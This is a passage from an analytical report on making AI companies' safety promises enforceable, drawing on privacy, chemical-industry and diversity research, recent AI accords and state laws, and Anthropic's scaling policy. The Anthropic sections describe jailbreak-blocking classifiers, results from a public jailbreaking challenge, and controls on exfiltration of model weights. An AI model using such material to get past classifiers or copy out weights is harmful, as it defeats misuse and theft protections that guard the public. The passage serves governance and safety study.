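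Waldman studied a wider range of people through a survey of technology companies and their vendors, meetings at privacy conferences, and interviews over twenty months with engineers, lawyers and privacy professionals. This wasn't a random sample either. Some of the most critical comments came from former employees, who may be harder on a company than those who stayed. Much of the research took place around 2018, when the GDPR came into force and companies were hurrying to document their compliance, so paperwork may have been more prominent than usual.

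The most direct comparison comes from an earlier study, *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman 2018). Waldman interviewed lawyers who drafted privacy notices, and engineers and other technologists who designed products. Many of them thought of privacy as giving users notice, or as encryption. Few engineers remembered meeting one-on-one with a lawyer or privacy specialist about their work. Waldman concluded that Bamberger and Mulligan's account was "not yet fully realized". A privacy chief could have the board's attention while engineers built the product without privacy advice.

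Both sides use the word "managerialization" for privacy becoming part of a company's routines. Bamberger and Mulligan mean it as praise, because they want people with privacy training inside each business team. For Edelman and Waldman, it is the stage at which the company's interests start to determine what the law means. Both could happen in one company. A specialist might persuade a team to collect less data, then write a checklist for its next product, and the team might use the checklist as a reason not to call the specialist.

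Outside pressure seems to make the better result more likely. Waldman found that companies that had faced strong regulatory action were more successful at building privacy into their products. Bamberger and Mulligan's American officers were watched by the FTC, campaigners and the press, and Yahoo changed after a public scandal. In Edelman's account, by contrast, the judges who should have examined companies' measures gradually stopped doing so. Open wording is therefore most useful to an internal expert when someone outside keeps asking whether the company's interpretation is good enough.

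This conclusion is still fairly weak. The interviews show how much influence privacy staff had and how companies organized the work, but they don't measure how much privacy users ended up with. A powerful privacy officer might have made little difference to users.

### Writing a clause that staff can use

Someone drafting an AI safety promise can't know who will interpret it in three years, so it is safer to state exactly who must act, by when, and what outsiders will see. The choice of tests can stay open, because it depends on technical knowledge that changes quickly. If a policy names a particular test, staff may have to keep running it long after it has stopped being useful.

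Waldman's proposals for privacy support the same conclusion. They include clearer rules, properly independent audits and a requirement for executives to sign off on privacy programmes, with penalties if they mislead regulators. The sign-off requirement follows the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made executives sign their companies' financial statements after a series of accounting scandals. The FTC included a similar requirement in its 2019 settlement with Facebook.

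But Dobbin describes how companies responded to the same Act by adopting new ethics codes, and how the consultants they hired wrote standard codes with no force. Waldman would therefore also judge managers by results, such as whether a new product collects only the data it needs, and not by whether someone completed the assessment.

Suppose an AI company's draft policy contains this invented clause:

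> We will conduct appropriate safety testing of our frontier models and put adequate safeguards in place before deployment.

A safety advocate who quotes this at a launch meeting won't get far. A product manager can reply that three days of testing was appropriate, or that giving the model to fifty customers as a preview isn't deployment. Like the 2023 White House pledge, the clause also omits what happens if the testers find a problem. A more useful version would be:

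> Before anyone outside the company can use a new or substantially changed frontier model, the safety testing team will have the release version for at least 15 working days and will choose the tests. The team's head will sign a report giving the tests, the results, any unfinished tests, and the team's reasons for believing the tests would have found a serious danger. The chief executive will sign the release decision and answer any objection from the team in writing. We will publish the report and any answer on the day of release, omitting only details that could help someone cause harm. We will not release the model without both signatures. Only the board can make an exception, and it will publish its reasons within five working days.

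The number of days is only an example, and a real company would have to work out how long its tests take. The parts of the clause do different jobs:

| Part of the promise | Wording | How it helps safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the model | Exact | Handing over the model late delays the launch, so product teams have a reason to hand it over early |
| Choice of tests | Open, but the testing team decides | The team can replace an outdated test without asking executives to revise the policy |
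| Signatures | Exact | The chief executive has to overrule the team personally and in writing |
| Publication | Exact | Outsiders learn which tests the team did not finish |
| Missing signature | Exact | The release waits by default, so the advocate doesn't have to persuade anyone to stop it |

The sentence about reasons is meant to make box-ticking harder. A company could spend 15 days running easy tests and publish a long report, but it would find it more awkward to explain in public why those tests would have revealed a dangerous ability, because outside experts could point out the flaws. Waldman wanted a completed form to no longer be enough for privacy, and this is the same idea applied to the quality of testing.

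Some of the wording is still open. An executive who wants to avoid the wait could argue that a model isn't "substantially changed", and people could easily disagree about what counts as "serious danger". The company could replace "substantially changed" with a number, such as the amount of extra computing used in training, but developers might then stay just below it. Numbers and thresholds also need interpretation, and Anthropic's capability thresholds have caused disputes. It may be better to keep the phrase and let the head of testing decide what counts as a substantial change, subject to an appeal to the board.

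Executives may well refuse to sign all of this, especially the automatic wait. If they will accept only one exact term, publication on the day of release is probably the one to ask for. It leaves the final decision with the chief executive but makes a rushed test much harder to hide.

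## Deciding who can enforce the promise: industry pledges, government accords and law

Even a well-worded promise needs someone who can act when the company breaks it, and most AI safety pledges name no one. The American chemical industry ran a large safety programme for more than a decade without naming an enforcer either, and researchers have measured how its members' pollution and accidents changed.

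### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's main American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and dealing with neighbours. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result.

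The codes listed things to do but set no targets. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a scheme to save office paper might have been enough. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

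King and Lenox used a federal register of toxic emissions to track 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Members of the programme polluted more than comparable companies when it began, and improved more slowly afterwards.

The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. However, that method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were more confident that members had done no better than other companies. Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could have reported a large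 reduction that Responsible Care did nothing to cause.

Companies also chose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. If the companies that joined were struggling to clean up, the programme would look worse than it was. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining now costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant may end up in the programme although nothing has changed there.

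Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year. The method assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread between states, for example from New Jersey to Louisiana. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and mostly found no difference, so the size of the increase is doubtful. Neither version found that membership reduced the average member's pollution.

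King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked as a "smoke screen". Outsiders can tell careful companies from careless ones when each responds to public pressure in its own way, but this becomes harder when they all adopt the same codes, so a careless company faces less pressure to improve. Frontier safety frameworks could have the same effect if customers and reporters only check whether a company has one.

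But Responsible Care seems to have prevented accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership cut accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. A second method gave a drop of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The most likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and makes the news that day, while extra emissions mostly harm other people and do so slowly. An unenforced promise may therefore be more useful to AI staff who want to prevent an embarrassing security breach than to those worried about a danger to the public.

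The nuclear industry had a stronger arrangement. Its safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research crediting the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, though it also had fewer members to supervise and they competed less. King and Lenox concluded that "informed outsiders" may have to impose the penalties. Responsible Care had no outside certification until 2002.

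*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), a broader study, also found that outside supervision mattered. Among American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, those that promised to police themselves were more likely to do so when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment.

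Motive may explain both results. A facility that promises reform while a regulator is threatening it may only want the regulator to go away. One that volunteers probably has managers who already believe in the idea, and regular inspections give them a reason to keep at it. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor record were much less likely to keep their word, so self-policing promises seem to work worst at the companies that most need them.

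### What AI companies promised governments

AI companies have made three main sets of promises to governments, with little inspection to check whether they keep any of them. The White House's 2023 *Voluntary AI Commitments* has eight parts, including testing by outside experts and public reports on what models can do, but no enforcement clause. It applies only to models more powerful overall than the company's current best, so a cheaper or slightly weaker model is not covered.

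The pledge commits companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". An advocate could quote that line when asking for authority over a launch, but a manager could reply that the team already has a budget and a seat at the meeting. The companies said they intended the pledge to last until regulations covered the same issues, but they could leave at any time. Some parts of the pledge fared much better than others.

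The Seoul commitments were more useful because they set a deadline. Companies had to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to explain at what level a risk would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

As the summit opened, Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, and an update from Google DeepMind. The timing strongly suggests that the deadline pushed companies to publish. A reporter could easily check whether a company had published something. It was harder to check whether the company would refuse to deploy a dangerous model, and the commitments made nobody responsible for checking that.

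The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

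Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The accord created no new legal requirements, but it left open whether the measures could later become law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to several on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The last column below shows what the published commitments don't settle.

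| Deadline | Commitment | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | How demanding the controls will be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Who decides whether they are high enough |
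| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the meeting has to happen |

The first deadline is a good moment for safety staff to ask for people and computing time, since the company has told the White House that the team will exist by New Year. But a company that already has safety researchers could meet the deadline by giving some of them a new title. Each company also hires its own auditor, so the auditor may not be independent.

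The board review has the softest wording. The companies "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. It may still be the most valuable item, because a committee reviewing compliance will need to ask somebody what went wrong.

The accord has one of the two features that Short and Toffel found helpful, because the companies signed without an explicit threat of sanctions. It lacks the other, close inspection by a regulator. The government can call another meeting in February and ask who missed a deadline, which might embarrass a company that wants federal contracts. But that would do little to help an employee whose executives are on good terms with the administration.

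### Laws that can punish a breach

State and European laws name an enforcer. They also make some of the companies' existing promises legally binding, so an advocate may be able to cite the same promise as both company policy and a legal duty.

| Commitment | Who can act on a breach | What they can use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pledge and Seoul commitments | Nobody named | Public criticism | Voluntary |
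| 2026 White House Accord | Nobody named | Public criticism, or a later law | First deadlines on 31 December |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State authorities | Findings from yearly independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
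| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Power to fine model developers began in August 2026 |

California's law has the most direct effect on a company's own promises. If a large developer's framework contains a 15-day testing period, launching after ten days may violate the law, even though the law itself doesn't require 15 days. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether the company is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

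California's fines are small for the companies they cover. The state's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. In Europe, a company with revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion, or 3% of its revenue. The California fine probably matters less than what comes with it, such as an investigation, demands for documents and a public finding that the company broke its word.

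New York's law also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days in most cases. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York has already opened registration for developers. To meet the 72-hour deadline, whoever handles incidents at an AI company will need a way to reach executives quickly, and safety staff can ask for one now.

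Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could give the state the informed outsiders that King and Lenox wanted, though the first ones are more than a year away.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they do so by signing the voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means. A signatory that ignores the code loses an easy way to show compliance and gives a regulator that can fine it reason to ask questions.

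In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court could remove the duties these laws impose, and until one does, a company that ignored California's law because of the order would be taking a legal risk.

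### When a broken promise counts as deception

Even a voluntary promise can lead to a lawsuit if it misleads customers. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a company deceives people if it says or omits something that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and that is material, meaning it would probably affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

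A regulator can take action against a company it believes has broken a public promise, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did with Google. Google had promised in its privacy policy to ask for consent before using personal information for a new purpose. In 2010 it launched a social network, Buzz, using information from people's email accounts, and the FTC accused it of breaking that promise. Google settled in 2011 without a fine but accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. The following year it paid $22.5 million after the FTC accused it of violating the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

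A privacy officer has much more leverage once the company is under such an FTC order, because executives know that another false statement could cost the company money. An advocate at a company the FTC has never investigated doesn't have this advantage.

An AI safety framework would be harder to enforce in this way. The FTC would have to show that skipping a biology safety test mattered to people who bought a chatbot subscription. A statement such as "we take safety seriously" is too vague to be false, and a company that changes its policy before it changes its conduct may not have deceived anyone. The agency must also be willing to bring the case. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described an administration that relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

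State attorneys general can enforce similar consumer laws and may be more eager to do so. Private plaintiffs can sometimes sue under these laws too. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike in California, alleging that it had made false statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's supreme court ruled in 2002 that the statements could count as commercial speech, so false-advertising law could apply to them. Nike settled for $1.5 million. California has since limited such suits to people who lost money or property, which might include someone who paid for an AI product because of its safety claims.

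A promise can also matter after an accident. Wildeford explains that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most developers promise to run a certain test and do so, a company that skipped it may have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care, even if it never signed a pledge.

An industry pledge can also help a company defend itself. King and Lenox warned that a chemical company could cite its membership of Responsible Care as evidence that it followed accepted practice. The judges in Edelman's research similarly accepted complaints procedures. A weak industry pledge might protect companies in court better than no pledge, which gives safety staff a reason to care how strong their competitors' promises are.

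### How lawyers strengthen a promise, and weaken it

Once someone outside can sue or fine the company, its lawyers have a professional reason to side with safety staff. This can help safety staff well before any breach. In June 2026 an executive order called for developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their models. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised clients to consider whether their release schedules should allow up to 30 days for it. A product manager may well plan for a delay suggested by a law firm, even though a safety researcher who asked for the same 30 days would have a hard time getting them.

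Companies also need to check their public statements. If a company announces that it has followed its framework, and the framework required six tests, a careful lawyer will ask the testing team whether it finished all six. The team can then refuse to confirm something false. This gives the team modest power, even if no one else agrees that the unfinished test was important.

Records work in a similar way. An investigator who asks whether the company followed its framework will want to see test reports and emails from the time, so an executive who rejects a written warning has to consider how that decision would look later. The privacy staff Waldman studied kept logs largely to protect their companies, but a log that includes testers' objections can also protect the testers.

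Some executives and lawyers will draw the opposite lesson and discourage people from writing their worries down. They may also route sensitive discussions through the legal department, where the company can often keep them confidential. Safety staff should settle early what goes into the permanent record, because a rule they propose during a dispute will look like an attempt to build a case.

California's SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report it to the authorities or to a manager who can deal with it, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law defines a danger as catastrophic if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

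This would cover many of the people who test frontier models, but it leaves out most of the work that Ali and colleagues' interviewees did on fairness. It also doesn't protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper. California's general whistleblower law may fill part of the gap, since it protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute to a government agency or a manager. A product engineer who reports that a large developer skipped a test required by its framework may now be reporting a breach of SB 53, whereas before 2026 it would only have been a breach of company policy.

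The drawback is that lawyers also edit the promise. Each exact statement is something the company could be sued over, so their natural advice is to make fewer of them. Suppose a safety team drafts this invented sentence:

> We will complete biological-risk tests before every release.

It might come back from the legal department as:

> We aim to conduct biological-risk tests, where appropriate, before major releases.

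The second version would be very hard to break. "Aim" excuses failure, "where appropriate" lets the company skip the tests, and "major" lets it decide which releases count. Laws like SB 53 add to the temptation to write vaguely because they make a framework's wording binding.

Facing a similar problem, Nike held back its annual corporate responsibility report after the 2002 ruling, saying it couldn't risk being sued over the contents. The lawsuit was meant to make Nike's statements more truthful, but for a while it reduced how much the company told the public.

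A safety team will make more progress with the company's lawyers if it separates what the company controls from what it doesn't. No company can truthfully guarantee that its tests will catch every dangerous ability, and a lawyer is right to strike out such a promise. But the company can control whether the tests take place, who signs the report and when it comes out. An advocate can accept "aim" in promises about what the tests will catch and hold out for "will" in promises about running the tests and reporting the results.

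### The risk of promising together

Safety staff often want competitors to make the same promise, since executives will ask why their company should wait while others launch. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. King and Lenox give this as one reason the chemical association had so little power to punish its members.

On 18 September 2026, paying subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Their main evidence is that Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies publicly expressed agreement the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement signed by senior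 employees at several AI companies, which asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

These are only allegations, and leaders who publicly agree with an essay haven't necessarily made a deal. But good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed with each other to delay models for safety could face the same objection.

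The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A company that publishes its own framework faces much less antitrust risk than one that agrees on release dates with a rival. Amodei had seen this risk and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to enable them.

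The suit could still make ordinary safety work harder. Under the September accord, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice, and those meetings will probably now include lawyers. Sharing a method for testing models is much easier to defend than discussing how long each company will wait before launching one. Safety staff who want to share testing methods should get written advice on what they can discuss, because otherwise a cautious legal department may tell them to stop talking to their counterparts altogether.

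## Giving the promise an owner and a place in launch decisions

When a product team changes its launch plan, someone inside the company has to notice that the promise applies. Busy people will usually assume that this is someone else's job, and a state attorney general may act only months after the promise is broken. The best evidence on whether it helps to assign this job to a specific person comes from workplace diversity, a goal many American employers adopted and then struggled to act on.

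### What worked in 708 workplaces

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, studied 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Larger employers have to report the race and sex of their managers to the government every year. The researchers combined these reports with telephone interviews in which personnel managers said when their workplace had started or dropped each of seven diversity measures. They then compared each workplace before and after a measure began, allowing for changes in its size, its legal troubles and the local labour market.

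Three of the measures made someone responsible for progress. An employer could write an affirmative action plan with yearly goals and an officer to pursue them, set up a committee of people from several departments, or hire full-time diversity staff. Employers also tried to reduce managers' bias by training them or by including diversity in their performance reviews. Some used networking groups and mentoring to make women and minority employees less isolated.

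The table shows how the odds that a manager came from each group changed after an employer adopted each measure. For small groups, the change in odds is close to the percentage change in their share of managers.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
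| Training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Diversity in performance reviews | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking groups | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

Only committees and full-time staff were followed by gains for all three groups. Training had little effect or did slight harm, although 39% of the workplaces used it by 2002. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) cite a more recent review that also found diversity training had little or no effect.

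Kalev and colleagues explain the difference using the sociologist Max Weber's argument that executives with a specialized goal should appoint specialists and give them authority. Otherwise, employees tend to keep their old routines after the company announces something new. A manager might leave a training course sincerely meaning to promote more women, then fill the next vacancy in the usual way because it's urgent. A diversity officer will still be there when the vacancy comes up. A committee may work partly by making people in several departments answerable for the goal. Committees also need no extra staff, yet fewer than one in five workplaces had one.

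The weaker measures (training, performance reviews, networking and mentoring) also each worked somewhat better for one group if the employer had put someone in charge of diversity.

Federal rules told companies that sold to the government to write an affirmative action plan and appoint an officer with "authority, resources, support of and access to top management". Even so, 7% of the contractors in the study never had a plan, and winning a contract did not by itself lead to more diverse management. Inspections seem to have mattered more. About a third of the contractors had been through a federal compliance review, after which the odds of being in management rose by about 8% for both white women and black men.

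Contractors also got more out of training. At these companies, training was followed by an 11% rise in the odds for white women and a 9% rise for black men. At other companies, the odds fell by 9% for white women and 11% for black women. Kalev and colleagues think this is probably because the federal rules led contractors to make someone responsible.

The study was observational, so the gains may not have come from the measures themselves. An employer that hires diversity staff, for example, may already have decided to promote more women. But the results were similar when the researchers looked only at employers that adopted a given measure at some point, and early adopters, who were presumably the keenest, did no better than late ones. These findings make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out. The gains were also small in absolute terms, since a committee raised black women's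 share of managers from about 1.4% to 1.8%.

A diversity officer can track progress by counting how many managers come from underrepresented groups each year. The owner of an AI safety promise has no comparable number, because most of the harms the promise is meant to prevent haven't happened. The owner therefore has to influence individual decisions, and needs to hear about them early enough to do so.

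### Anthropic's thresholds and its Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows what this involves at an AI company. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company's models at the time needed only ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without people. If the company developed such a model before the safeguards were ready, it would pause training or delay the release.

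Later versions made the trigger more specific. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reached the ASL-3 threshold for weapons if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If testers couldn't show that a model was safely below this threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. This default is valuable to safety advocates because tests of dangerous abilities are often inconclusive.

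The policy also had an owner, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved decisions to train or release models, checked major contracts against the policy and monitored whether the work had enough resources. Employees could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and the officer had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk.

Before a release that needed full testing, the chief executive and the officer would read a report on the model's abilities and, if the model needed ASL-3, another on its safeguards. If they decided to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

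On paper, this is a stronger position than the one held by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. But the policy had no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and either of them could decide what unintentionally ambiguous wording meant.

According to the website AI Productivity, co-founder Sam McCandlish held the job until 2024, when another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, took over. A co-founder can expect a quick answer from any department, unlike a newly hired compliance manager. However, Kaplan was also chief science officer, and presumably wanted the next model to come out. The policy dealt with part of this problem by sending complaints about the officer to a board member.

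### From a sentence to a working safeguard

ASL-3 remained a plan until 2025. Anthropic's testers had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below the weapons threshold but expected its successors to come close, so the company began preparing the ASL-3 safeguards early. The next top model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on the tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold, but switched on the safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule that out.

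Before Anthropic could build the safeguards, it had to decide what its promise meant. The policy called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company considered whether this meant guarding against every path to harm, and rejected that reading as disproportionate. It decided to identify the most likely paths and put "significant obstacles" in them. Mostly, this meant making it hard to find a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably gets past a model's refusals on a whole subject. Anthropic explained its choice openly, but as in the process Edelman described, the organization that had to comply decided what compliance meant.

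The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic had tested an earlier set, which covered chemical weapons, in a public challenge. Of the 339 people who got past those classifiers on the first of eight questions, only four got past them on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. The company warned that its products used smaller classifiers, which might be easier to get past, though it also tested versions close to release.

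Karnofsky (2026) worked with METR on the original idea for responsible scaling policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 as an adviser to the Responsible Scaling Officer. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the work needed across the company before classifiers could protect anyone. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and adjust them whenever the classifiers changed. Someone had to deal with customers who complained that the classifiers had blocked harmless work, and decide which of them could have an exemption. The company also had to get partners that offered Claude on their own platforms to run the same protections.

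The people who did this work had different bosses and priorities, and didn't all agree on what was dangerous. The officer met regularly with many departments and heard about decisions that might weaken the safeguards, while Karnofsky advised teams on what the policy required. He believes that Anthropic's models would not have become as hard to jailbreak on these subjects without something very like the policy. He thinks the policy's force came mostly from everyone knowing that this was a public goal that leadership supported, so anything that endangered it met "friction and potential escalation".

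The decision to exempt a customer from the classifiers, for example, needs an owner. A vaccine laboratory may need answers that the classifiers block, and a salesperson may fear losing the account. Anthropic's staff vetted such customers by hand, checking that each organization was legitimate, protected its systems and had followed Anthropic's usage rules. They continued to monitor exempted customers and could turn the classifiers back on for them.

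Partner platforms are harder for outsiders to check. The policy required Anthropic to document how its safeguards would work in another company's systems. Anthropic wrote this documentation but kept it internal for confidentiality.

### Mixed results on security

ASL-3 also covered theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without safeguards. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls. The most unusual one limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are so large, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing.

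Anthropic had also estimated in the policy that this level of security would take roughly 5–10% of employees. It reported 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent" roles. A security team can cite an estimate like this when asking for staff, but executives can also use it to work out the fewest people they can get away with assigning.

Karnofsky thinks the promise made the company build up its security faster, which he considers good. He is less sure the effort was well directed, because the company focused so much on protecting the weights that it may have neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against all kinds of attack.

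Staff also disagreed about whether the safeguards had to stop even a skilled employee with authorized access from stealing the weights. Some thought they did, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought the policy didn't cover such employees. Karnofsky believes the company probably met this lower standard even without measures like the limits on outgoing data.

Changes to the policy probably added to the confusion. In March 2025, ASL-3 had to address threats from all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A new version took effect on 14 May, the same month as the launch. The text that Anthropic reprinted with its report excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that processed the weights.

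The ASL-3 promise no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the model. Anthropic did require a second person to approve anyone's access to the weights, but a security engineer who wanted stronger controls on these employees could no longer argue that ASL-3 required those controls. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included proposing changes to the policy, and an owner with that power can end a dispute by weakening the requirement.

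### Having to explain a change

When Anthropic switched on ASL-3, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it had met the standard for preventing misuse. Karnofsky worked on the report and found that writing it made people gather information from across the company, which showed them where the safeguards were weakest.

The report continued to affect decisions afterwards. When someone proposed an exemption or a change to how the classifiers worked, a colleague would often point out that "we'll have to explain why in our next update". The change could still go ahead, but it needed a reason that would look acceptable in print. This only applies to what the report describes, so if it leaves out the arrangement on a partner's platform, nobody has to explain to readers why that arrangement changed.

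Karnofsky has a stake in this story because he helped invent these policies, advised on the safeguards and led the February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the implied promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. He might be inclined to praise the parts of the old policy that the rewrite kept and criticize the parts it removed. But he also volunteers that he is unsure whether the classifiers, the old policy's main success, were worth all the effort, and concedes that the researchers might have spent their time better.

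Anthropic (2026) also credited the policy with stronger safeguards in its official assessment, but the company was again defending the same rewrite. Its documents from May 2025 are better evidence because they came out nine months earlier. They confirm that the classifiers, the vetting and the security controls existed, but not what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Some other companies have since built similar classifiers, so Anthropic might have built its own anyway. But those companies had frameworks too, so their example doesn't settle whether it would have.

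In a long reply to Karnofsky's post, a reader disputed that the classifiers were a success. The reader estimated that someone could still jailbreak any model with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay a person planning a biological attack. The estimate is rough, as the reader had an amateur's background in computer security and admitted thinking about the question for perhaps five hours. Anthropic's challenge suggested a figure closer to 50 hours, but for a different set of classifiers. If the reader is right, the policy got the company to act, but the result was the second kind of decoupling that Bromley and Powell described, in which people carry out a policy faithfully and it has little effect.

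A public goal with a senior owner probably got many departments to cooperate, which also fits the findings on diversity. The stronger claim, that they wouldn't have cooperated otherwise, rests largely on Karnofsky's judgement. The safeguards have outlasted the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to maintain or improve them.

### A procedure for launches

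A safety team whose company has just published a promise could propose a procedure based on these two cases. The procedure needs a named owner, a list of the decisions affected, a deadline for evidence, a rule for exceptions, a log and a regular report to the board.

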